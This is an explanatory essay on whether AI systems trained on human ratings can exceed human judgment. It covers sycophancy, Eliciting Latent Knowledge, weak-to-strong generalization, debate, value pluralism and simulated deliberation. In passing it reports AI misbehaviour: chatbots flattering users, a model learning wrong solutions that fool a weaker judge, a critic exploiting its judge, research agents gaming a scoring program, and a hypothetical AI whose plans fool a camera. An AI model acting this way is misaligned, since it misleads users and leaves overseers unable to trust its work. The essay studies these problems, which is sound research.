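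Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with added examples in which the better response lacked the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with the human majority across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and general performance changed little. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (by 22.8 percentage points) and jargon (by 17.1).

The new data raised the reward models' disagreement with people about sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original models already chose sycophantic responses somewhat less often than people did, and the new data widened the gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection because they used people's preferences as the standard. Sharma and colleagues wanted truthful responses even where people prefer flattery, so by their standard it could be an improvement. Which judgment is right depends on whether people's liking for sycophancy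 is an error.

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a user's false claim. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. In Maria's example, this penalty is 0.7, which makes the two scores equal and leaves the chatbot agreeing with her mistake 30% of the time. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is often implicit. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

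A penalty of 0.7 only stops the bias from making things worse. Restoring the correct difference of −0.5 requires a penalty of 1.2. Developers can work out the smaller penalty from the reward model's scores, but the larger one depends on how much raters overvalue agreement, and their ratings don't contain that information. Even the smaller penalty requires someone to decide which of the users' claims are false. Methods that give less weight to suspect ratings, like the one Horter and colleagues tested, depend on a similar judgment.

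### Does sycophancy support the 2018 argument?

Sycophancy is close to what Steinhardt and Evans warned about. Developers modeled human choices without accounting for a systematic error, and the error became part of what the system optimized. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that this is a structural flaw in learning from positive preferences, which no amount of preference data can remove. Maria's example supports this claim for data of the same kind, but it doesn't rule out that different information could help, such as corrections from someone who knows that antibiotics don't cure colds.

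Yudkowsky argues more generally, in a passage that opens the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns their ratings faithfully will learn the errors too. One participant asked why a reward model that was only slightly wrong would be catastrophic. The other answered that it would be fine if it were only slightly wrong everywhere, but that in many situations people's ratings are very far from what they want. As an example of how even ordinary memory distorts ratings, he described a day at a theme park where waiting in line took up 95% of the time but only about 30% of what he remembered.

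Yudkowsky's description also supports the opposite conclusion. If an error is regular and easy to describe, designers can train against it. They have done so for sycophancy, with partial success. Claude 1.3 gave way to almost any objection, whereas Opus 5 held its verdicts on Huang and Zhang's moral stories whatever the user said. This shows that a commercial model need not give way to a user's opinion. It doesn't show which remedy worked, because the two tests were different and Huang and Zhang did not study how Anthropic trained Opus 5. On this reading, developers don't need a complete model of human error as long as they can find and correct the important errors one at a time.

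That approach depends on someone noticing the error. Sycophancy is relatively easy to notice when a user is wrong about a fact, and users complained about GPT-4o within days. An error that raters, testers and developers all share would produce no such complaints. Sycophancy is also hard to define precisely. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways researchers measure it and noted that the research does not examine whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

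The problem is hardest when the error concerns values. Suppose Maria asks a chatbot whether it is all right to have cake every night, and raters prefer a reply telling her to enjoy it. If she would rather be healthy, that reply is flattery, and penalizing agreement would serve her better. But she may have thought about it and prefer the cake, in which case the reply respects her values and the penalty would train the chatbot to nag her.

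## Can a model trained on human judgment improve on it?

Anyone who knows that antibiotics don't cure colds can correct a sycophantic reply that says they do. A wrong reply is harder to correct when no rater, tester or developer knows the right answer. A model that only mimicked people in such cases would repeat their mistakes, as Christiano warned in 2015. To improve on human judgment, a model would have to use other things it has learned to correct the labels people gave it.

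### True answers and believable answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI searches through possible actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each, and takes the actions whose predicted footage people would rate best. Some of its plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might protect the diamond, or it might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it.

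To predict the footage from a camera that someone has tampered with, the AI needs to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers could therefore add a "reporter", a part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases, where people know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

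- A direct translator finds what the AI's calculations imply about the diamond and puts that into human terms.
- A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and gives that as its answer.

In simple cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favor either. But if a thief has tampered with the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

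Human mistakes give the simulator an advantage over the translator. Suppose people label 10,000 simple cases and get 100 of them wrong. The translator matches 9,900 labels, but the simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 10,000. More labels of the same quality would only increase this advantage.

As in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, two explanations fit the same data, and choosing between them takes an assumption that the data do not supply. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose. One is to reward a reporter whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, since a simulator could ignore much of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that a person would find believable.

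Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, but they thought it plausible that ordinary training would produce the translator, since translating what the model already represents may be the most natural way to answer. They also thought that honest answers to quite narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful AI, which would achieve much of what ambitious value learning aimed to do.

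"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a diamond as its example because the diamond's location is a plain fact. The question of whether Maria should give up cake is different, because people dispute whether it has an answer beyond what she would conclude under good conditions. If it has no such answer, a direct translator would have nothing to translate.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for an experiment that researchers could run before superhuman AI exists. Their team at OpenAI used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, with mistakes. They trained the large model, or student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model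 on correct answers, to see how well it could do. They measured success as

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75. A perfect imitation of the supervisor would score 0.

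Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, including some about ethics, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. On the task closest to value learning, predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. Even a student with a perfect score on that task would only be predicting people's preferences, including any bias toward flattery.

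Burns and colleagues favored the explanation that a student has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so the labels mainly indicate which task to do. This is also the main reason for optimism about human supervision. But a student that trains for too long on faulty labels starts to reproduce the faults, and with unlimited labels it should end up copying its supervisor exactly. The researchers reduced this problem by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. For the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

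"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also gives two reasons why people supervising a superhuman AI might do worse than the small models in its experiment. First, a large model may find a small model's errors hard to imitate, but a model trained on human writing can predict human errors very well, so it could easily learn to imitate its supervisors' judgments, mistakes included. Second, the pretraining data already contained human-level work on tasks like those in the experiment. The experiment therefore shows that a weak supervisor can draw out abilities that people have demonstrated in text, but not whether people could draw out better judgment than anyone has written down.

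Later theory supports part of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 paper, proved limits on the student's errors that depend on the supervisor's quality, and it too advises against training for long on weak labels.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another of their methods failed on programming.

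One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, amounts to learning a mistake model. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of examples and relies more on the strong model's own predictions where the supervisor seems unreliable. When the researchers applied it to helpfulness ratings with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the score improved by only half a point, which could be chance. The larger model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, although the researchers suspected that a better way of asking for them would help.

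The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a program that scored them against hidden correct answers, an advantage nobody has with values. They sometimes exploited the test instead of solving the problem, for instance by finding that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right.

### Helping the judge

Another approach is to help people judge better. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Its proponents hope that defending a falsehood is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

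Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical of them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgments from 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. The judges' accuracy changed as follows:

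| Study | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped both mainstream and skeptical judges in the COVID-19 study. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. In the second study, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain why initial accuracy was below 50%. Even after the debates, the judges were only modestly more accurate than chance.

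Results for AI judges were mixed. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on tests with programming and logic problems. A critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together than when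 the advisers debated, while stronger judges did slightly worse with the collaborative format.

Developers can also use debate in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Shah was one of the authors. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak of 72.6%. When the same model also learned to criticize solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on correct answers gave 77.3%. If the version without a critic counts as the starting point, debate recovered

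(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

or 45% of the gap. But the critic could exploit the judge as well. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length.

These experiments all used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell that debate helped. Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need methods like debate, because these judgments have no correct labels. Without such labels, nobody could directly measure whether debate had improved a judge's values or only changed them.

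### Mathematics and values

In mathematics, proof checkers can judge a model's work without sharing human weaknesses. These programs test each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. A model can try a vast number of arguments and learn from the ones that pass, including arguments no person would have thought of. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, and proof checkers confirmed the results. Elasky and colleagues note that models lag in "fuzzier" fields such as creative writing, where training still depends largely on ratings from people or other models.

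No program can check a claim about values in this way. The nearest substitute is human approval, which is what a model would need to improve on. A model can still correct the factual beliefs behind a value judgment. If Maria feels guilty about her cake because she thinks it causes her headaches, better medical knowledge may change her mind. That would improve her judgment, but it wouldn't settle how much pleasure is worth how much health.

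A model might manage without a checker if truths about values fit together well enough for it to infer the missing ones. Truths about geography fit together this way. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, so a model that has learned enough true sentences can fill gaps and catch errors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a "web of truth" into which lies don't fit. Queloz (2025) argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that values may not form such a web.

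His argument starts from value pluralism, the view that many distinct values, such as honesty, kindness, liberty and equality, can conflict and can't be measured in a common unit. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is wrong, but honesty and kindness may both give us genuine reasons to act even when they conflict, and someone who tells a kind lie can reasonably regret it. On this view, a contradiction between moral judgments is not always a sign of error, so a developer who filters a model's judgments for consistency may be removing something true.

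Pluralism also threatens the idea of a utility function. Queloz gives the example of choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting. Suppose Maria thinks neither is better. An extra $100 a year in consulting probably wouldn't settle her choice, as it would if the two were exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are not equal but neither is better. A utility function cannot represent this, because it has to give one career a higher number or give both the same number, in which case the extra $100 would settle the choice.

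Utilitarians reject pluralism because they think all values can be measured on one scale, and Kantians deny that moral duties ever truly conflict. If pluralism is right, a model might still learn how thoughtful people weigh values case by case, even if no system lies behind their choices. Queloz accepts that a model could learn to predict which considerations a person would find relevant, but he argues that it could not settle for her which matters most, because making that judgment is part of deciding for herself. This limit matters little for an adviser that leaves the decision to Maria, but much more for an AI that maximizes a fixed statement of her values, since that AI would settle these questions without her.

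### Extending "human" and "flourishing"

In 2023 Armstrong warned that nobody has definitions of "human" and "flourishing" that cover every future situation. Suppose engineers could make a working digital copy of Maria's brain. The copy would be human if the word means anyone with a human mind, but not if it means a living member of the species. Both definitions give the same answer for everyone who has ever lived, so the way people ordinarily use the word can't settle which is right. Human writing includes stories and philosophical essays about such copies, but the writers disagree. An AI instructed to protect humans might therefore treat the copy as a person or as a file.

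One reader of Armstrong's post expected concepts to extend well if they are "natural abstractions", roughly categories that any capable learner would find useful. "Tree" seems more likely to be one than "flourishing". Another reader pointed out that people do not share one concept of flourishing, and suggested aiming for improvements that everyone could support. This would avoid choosing one person's idea of a good life over another's, but someone would still have to decide whether "everyone" includes the copy.

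In a comment on Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked whether an AI could learn to solve philosophical problems by observing people's attempts, and then solve them better than people can. Dai also asked whether an AI could treat the values it learns as provisional, since people are still working out what they value. Shah agreed that this was a hard problem that the literature had not addressed.

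An AI that learned philosophy this way would need to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Its human examples would include many of both, and people often wouldn't agree on which were which. Dai considered a more modest goal, an AI that doesn't interfere with people's moral thinking, but doubted it would be much easier. If people had their own AI systems, each system would have to protect its user from manipulation by the others, which would require distinguishing manipulation from honest argument. Dai thought a system that could do this would be close to being able to help with the philosophy itself.

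### Advice that people rate above an expert's

Some studies seem to show that models already give better moral advice than people do. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness, as Neuroscience News reported in *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*.

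*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) set a higher standard by comparing GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the comparison involved 900 participants and 50 dilemmas, and nuance was the only measure without a significant difference.

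These ratings are good evidence that a model can write moral advice that ordinary people respect, and they support Barnett's claim that models can match common moral judgment. But they are weak evidence that the advice is better than the expert's. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* notes that people do not always recognize good advice, and that someone can seem more expert than they are. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated flattering replies higher, even though those replies made them less willing to apologize.

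Ratings also cannot distinguish the two reporters in the vault example. An adviser with excellent moral judgment and one that predicts what raters will admire could both score well. When their advice differs, raters favor the second. An adviser who condemned slavery in a slaveholding town in 1750 would probably have received poor ratings.

### Combining many people's judgments

Optimists can reply that a model can improve on most people's judgment without being wiser than the wisest person. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program, MedEthEx, that learned from a single medical ethicist's verdicts on a set of cases. It could only approximate what that ethicist would advise, and it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Language models learn from millions of people, including nurses who have cared for the dying and judges who have settled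 family disputes, and no individual has all this experience.

Combining judgments can also cancel errors. If 11 people each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 25% of the time. Combining judgments therefore helps when people are usually right and make different mistakes, but hurts when most of them make the same one.

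Carro and colleagues found some support for this approach. The most accurate method they tried with human judges was a weighted vote after a debate, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting did not significantly help AI judges. Discussion could also make judgments worse. In panels of similar judges, a minority judge who was right gave up their answer more often than one who was wrong corrected theirs. In more diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

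Someone still has to specify which judgments are best, but for many everyday questions that is not very controversial. Most people would trust what they think when calm and informed over what they think when angry. A model that learned to favor such judgments could plausibly give better moral advice than most individuals on problems people have faced many times. It would have much less to draw on in new situations, which few people have thought about carefully, and those few may all be making the same mistake.

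## Can language models simulate what people would want after reflection?

When few people have thought carefully about a question, combining their present opinions doesn't help much. An older idea is that an AI could work out what people would conclude if they did think carefully, and act on that. Its goal would be based on better-informed judgments that nobody has made yet, instead of preserving today's mistakes. The idea was purely theoretical for years, but language models can now imitate particular people, follow arguments and report changes of mind, so researchers can test small versions of it.

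### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's terms, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

In a harder case, Fred plans to kill Steve and explains that Steve is a danger to others, but inspecting Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, since a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. Reaching this conclusion requires giving Fred's wish to be a better person more weight than his hatred, as well as correcting his factual beliefs.

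Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should first work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It should act where these extrapolated wishes agree. He described three things that make an extrapolation less reliable:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he had one, yet complain if he didn't.
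- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would accept box B at once, but might find some conclusions of a much wiser Fred incomprehensible.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear preferences are, not just on how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be more willing to prevent things than to promote them. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it all. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should consult a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

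The procedure was only meant as a starting point, and it could replace itself with whatever procedure people would prefer on reflection. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, in which case the programmers' choice would still matter.

### A definition that nobody has to compute

In 2012 Christiano worked out a more formal proposal of this kind, using Bostrom's term "indirect normativity". Developers would define a process that produces a utility function instead of writing one themselves. They would record a great deal of data about a person and define her mathematically as a simple computation that fits the data. They would then define an imaginary setting in which she has enormous computing power and as much time as she wants, and can consult simulations of other people. The AI's utility function would be whichever one she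 eventually wrote down.

The result of this process is a mathematical fact, like a distant digit of pi, and an AI could make good guesses about it without anyone running the process. For example, the AI could be fairly sure that the person would not choose a utility function that favors killing everyone. Yudkowsky's proposal specifies how to extrapolate humanity's wishes and look for agreement, whereas Christiano's leaves such questions to the person in the imaginary setting.

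Christiano's approach only requires predicting something like what a person would write after thinking for a thousand years. The 2018 proof allows for such predictions, but it is a normative assumption that this behavior, rather than the person's other behavior, expresses their values.

### Dai's two stages

Wei Dai made a similar suggestion in 2018, in the comments on Shah's essay defining ambitious value learning. In the first stage, an AI would learn only how a person wants her life to go while she works out her values. She might want a safe place to think, talk with others and study philosophical problems, with some help but no pressure from the AI. In the second stage, the AI would predict the lives that fit this description and learn her full utility function from those lives alone.

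Shah replied that this was still ambitious value learning, with a mistake model built in. The mistake model assumes that people can be wrong in anything they do, except when they say how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most mistake models but could still be wrong. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but some might be better off if they let an AI argue with them about what they care about.

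Dai accepted the point about himself. He wanted to be free of manipulation only because he knew of no safe way to let an AI change his mind. If he knew of one, he might use it to avoid the work of figuring out his values alone. Shah agreed that the assumption was false but thought the result might still be good enough.

### Training on recorded deliberation

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, suggested a way to begin with language models. Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, starts from "mini-publics", small groups of randomly selected citizens who study a policy question, discuss it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody can convene one for each of the millions of value-laden choices that AI systems face. Leike proposed a much cheaper approximation:

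1. Collect questions that depend on values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with help from AI assistants, and record everything. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shaped her views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given what she wrote about herself.
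4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, then combine their conclusions by compromise or a vote.

Leike imagined a button in ChatGPT for objecting to an answer. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public, whose discussion the user could read or join. If the mini-public disagreed with the answer, the case could go to a human reviewer and then be used in training. Real people would still make the important decisions.

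He considered three measures of success: how well the model predicts the recorded words, how well participants think it represents them, and how often it reaches the same decision as a real mini-public. He thought the last came closest to measuring what matters, though it was also the most expensive.

Leike described the plan as a concrete step toward coherent extrapolated volition, but it aims only at what people today would decide after a discussion. If society's moral views changed, developers would record new deliberations, so the system would improve no faster than people do. Simulating wiser people would require making them better informed without changing their values, and Leike saw no easy way to do this because education tends to change values. He also warned that language models reproduce stereotypes, that the results depend heavily on how the system combines opinions, and that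 there is nobody to hold responsible when a decision goes wrong.

### Simulating people as they are

A simulation of Maria after reflection has to begin with a good simulation of Maria. The most thorough attempt comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they later revised using Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played games for money. The researchers then gave the language model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict her answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

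| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, party and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic facts were hardly more accurate than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. Predictions based on the interview and surveys together came within seven percentage points of people's consistency with their own answers. Fine-tuning a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions raised accuracy to 75.2%.

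These figures measure agreement with present opinions. The participants received no new arguments between the two surveys, and the study counted any change of mind in those two weeks as inconsistency. A simulation could score very well on this test and still be useless for predicting what Maria would think after a year of reflection.

The richer information did not make the simulated people less rational in the economic games, where their choices stayed closer than real people's to the ones that earn the most. This is a particular danger for extrapolation, because a simulated Maria who chooses more rationally than the real one may seem to have thought things over when the difference comes from the model's bias toward rational choices.

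Simulations of whole populations are also mostly designed to predict present opinion. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. The test data came from the kinds of opinion survey the system had trained on.

### Conversations that change people's minds

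In other experiments, real people do the reflecting. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., *Science*, 2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Participants wrote down their opinions on a social or political question. The system drafted statements that the group might endorse, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the likely favorite. The participants criticized this statement, and the system revised it.

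Tessler and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views also often changed and moved closer together, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions.

The study measured opinions after a short period of reflection, but it had no standard for judging whether the new opinions were better. A group can agree because its members found a good compromise or because a skillfully vague statement hid their differences. The machine also predicted which statements people would endorse at the time, not what they would come to believe.

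Deliberative polling offers a possible standard for what people would want after reflection. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey before and after studying balanced briefing materials, discussing the issues in small groups and questioning competing experts. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked whether talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions in the same direction as deliberative polling does. They assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policies from a set of 65 that earlier deliberative polls had covered, on subjects such as taxes, climate and chatbots. A control group talked about travel.

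On average, the chatbots moved opinions toward the positions that deliberation had favored. The association was statistically significant for both sets of questions, and the control group showed no such pattern. Deliberation had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the chatbot conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, since a chatbot may challenge people less than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

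This study does compare its results with opinions after reflection. It shows that models can influence people in somewhat the same way deliberation does, which is different from predicting where deliberation would lead. The average shifts in opinion could also match even if the models changed different people's minds than deliberation does, or changed them for worse reasons.

### The reactor panel

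In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Researchers can compare a simulated panel's answers with those of the real panel. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built 498 simulated participants from real respondents' survey records, chosen to match the panel's sex, age and initial opinions. Each simulated participant had the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. They answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and debated for three rounds in groups of six.

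The researchers repeated this with six language models. Among those who took a side, support for resuming construction was:

| Stage | Real panel | GPT-6-luna | Qwen-3.8-flash | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 69.5% | 89.0% | 28.7–89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 63.3% | 61.4% | 34.0–63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 30.6–49.1% |

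The real panel ended with a majority for resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority against it. Predicting no change from the first survey would have been off by 2.2 percentage points, while the best of the six models was off by 10.1. The models correctly reported the real poll's outcome when the researchers asked directly, but recall of that outcome did not explain the simulated results, since giving the plant a fictional name made little difference.

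The simulated people changed their minds, but often not because of one another. When each saw only its own earlier statements, the panels ended within nine percentage points of where they ended after a debate. In another test, the researchers showed each simulated person an argument against its current position. In every model, fewer changed sides when the argument came from another participant than when it had no named source. When the researchers presented the argument as the simulated person's own earlier statement, 81–93% changed sides.

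The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. The real panel met for three days, with moderators and expert presentations, while the simulated people had only short summaries and three rounds of debate. Each simulated person was also based on only five facts, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that two-hour interviews would have produced much more accurate starting opinions. It is unknown whether interviews would also improve predictions of how people change their minds.

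### Too much agreement

Simulated people also tend to be too alike. Suppose 60 out of 100 older women favor a policy. A model that assigns the majority view to every older woman predicts 60 of them correctly, but its simulated group is unanimous. Jang and colleagues found this kind of distortion in a separate experiment with 640 fictional Koreans. When asked for the two best options on a list, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for real people.

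Park and colleagues found that using interviews and surveys together closed 57% of the gap in variation between real people and simulations based on demographics. This is a large improvement, but rare views matter in moral questions. A simulation of moral progress most needs to represent the few people who objected to slavery when nearly everyone accepted it.

Uniformity can also be mistaken for the agreement that Yudkowsky hoped to find. Jang and colleagues simulated debates about eight policy questions in groups that started out entirely for a position, entirely against it or evenly divided. On six of the seven questions they could compare, the groups ended up close together wherever they started. The groups converged on the side that most of the simulated people had favored before any discussion, and on five of the questions the real population's opinion lay outside the range where they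 ended. It is more likely that the model drew the groups toward its default opinion than that they converged through reflection.

### Would people reach one answer?

Even a perfect simulation might not find a single answer. Shah broadly agreed that people who heard a convincing argument A but not B would end up with different life goals from people who heard B but not A. Suppose Maria first hears that her older self will have to live with the results of her diet. She gives up cake, and when people later talk about small pleasures, it sounds like an excuse. If she hears about small pleasures first, she may think just as carefully and come to see the worry about her health as joyless.

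One commenter in the 2018 discussion hoped that the order in which people hear arguments would rarely affect what they care about most, as long as nobody was trying to steer them. Developers could check this by simulating Maria's reflection 1,000 times with the arguments in different orders. If she gave up cake in 950 runs, the order would matter little. If she gave it up in 520, her volition would have a large spread, and Yudkowsky's AI would leave the choice to her. But the check works only if the simulated Maria is as changeable as the real one. If the model is biased toward one opinion, the simulation could produce a figure of 950 when the true figure was 520.

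The conclusion also depends on how far the extrapolation goes. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief of his tribe with a computer scientist who wonders about the long-term behavior of a mathematical game. If extrapolation turned the first into someone like the second, it is unclear in what sense the result would still be what the hunter-gatherer wanted. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt about looking for a hidden goal that all of humanity shares.

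Any description of good conditions for reflection is also a normative assumption. Maria might reflect alone or with her family, for a week or for ten years, with a doctor's advice or a priest's. Her behavior cannot show which of these conditions would lead her to what she really wants. Deliberative polls face a milder form of the same problem. Hewitt and colleagues note that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials and have no neutral standpoint from which to do so. They add that the method comes from Western liberal democracy, and that other traditions may not share its idea of good influence.

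Defenders can reply that people who disagree about a question often agree on the conditions for reflecting on it. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power can both accept that a panel should hear from both sides and that nobody should bribe it. An AI could also consider many reasonable sets of conditions and act only where they all lead to the same result. That would probably settle the easy cases, but not whether Maria should give up cake. An adviser could leave that choice to her, but a utility function has to assign a value to each option even if her possible future selves disagree.

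People may also object to a simulation's verdict, even an accurate one, because they did not take part in reaching it. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions but used to improve public discussion. Jang and colleagues similarly suggest that simulated debates may be more useful for raising arguments that people can consider themselves.

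### A better test

Researchers could combine Park and colleagues' interview method with a real deliberative poll. They would interview several hundred people and divide them at random into three groups. Two groups would deliberate, one after hearing the case for a policy first and the other after hearing the case against it first. The third group would only answer the survey again. Before the deliberation, a language model would predict each person's final answer from their interview and the briefing materials, and the researchers would seal the predictions.

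The third group would show how much answers change without deliberation. Comparing the other two would show how much the order of arguments affects real people's answers, and whether the model had predicted this effect.

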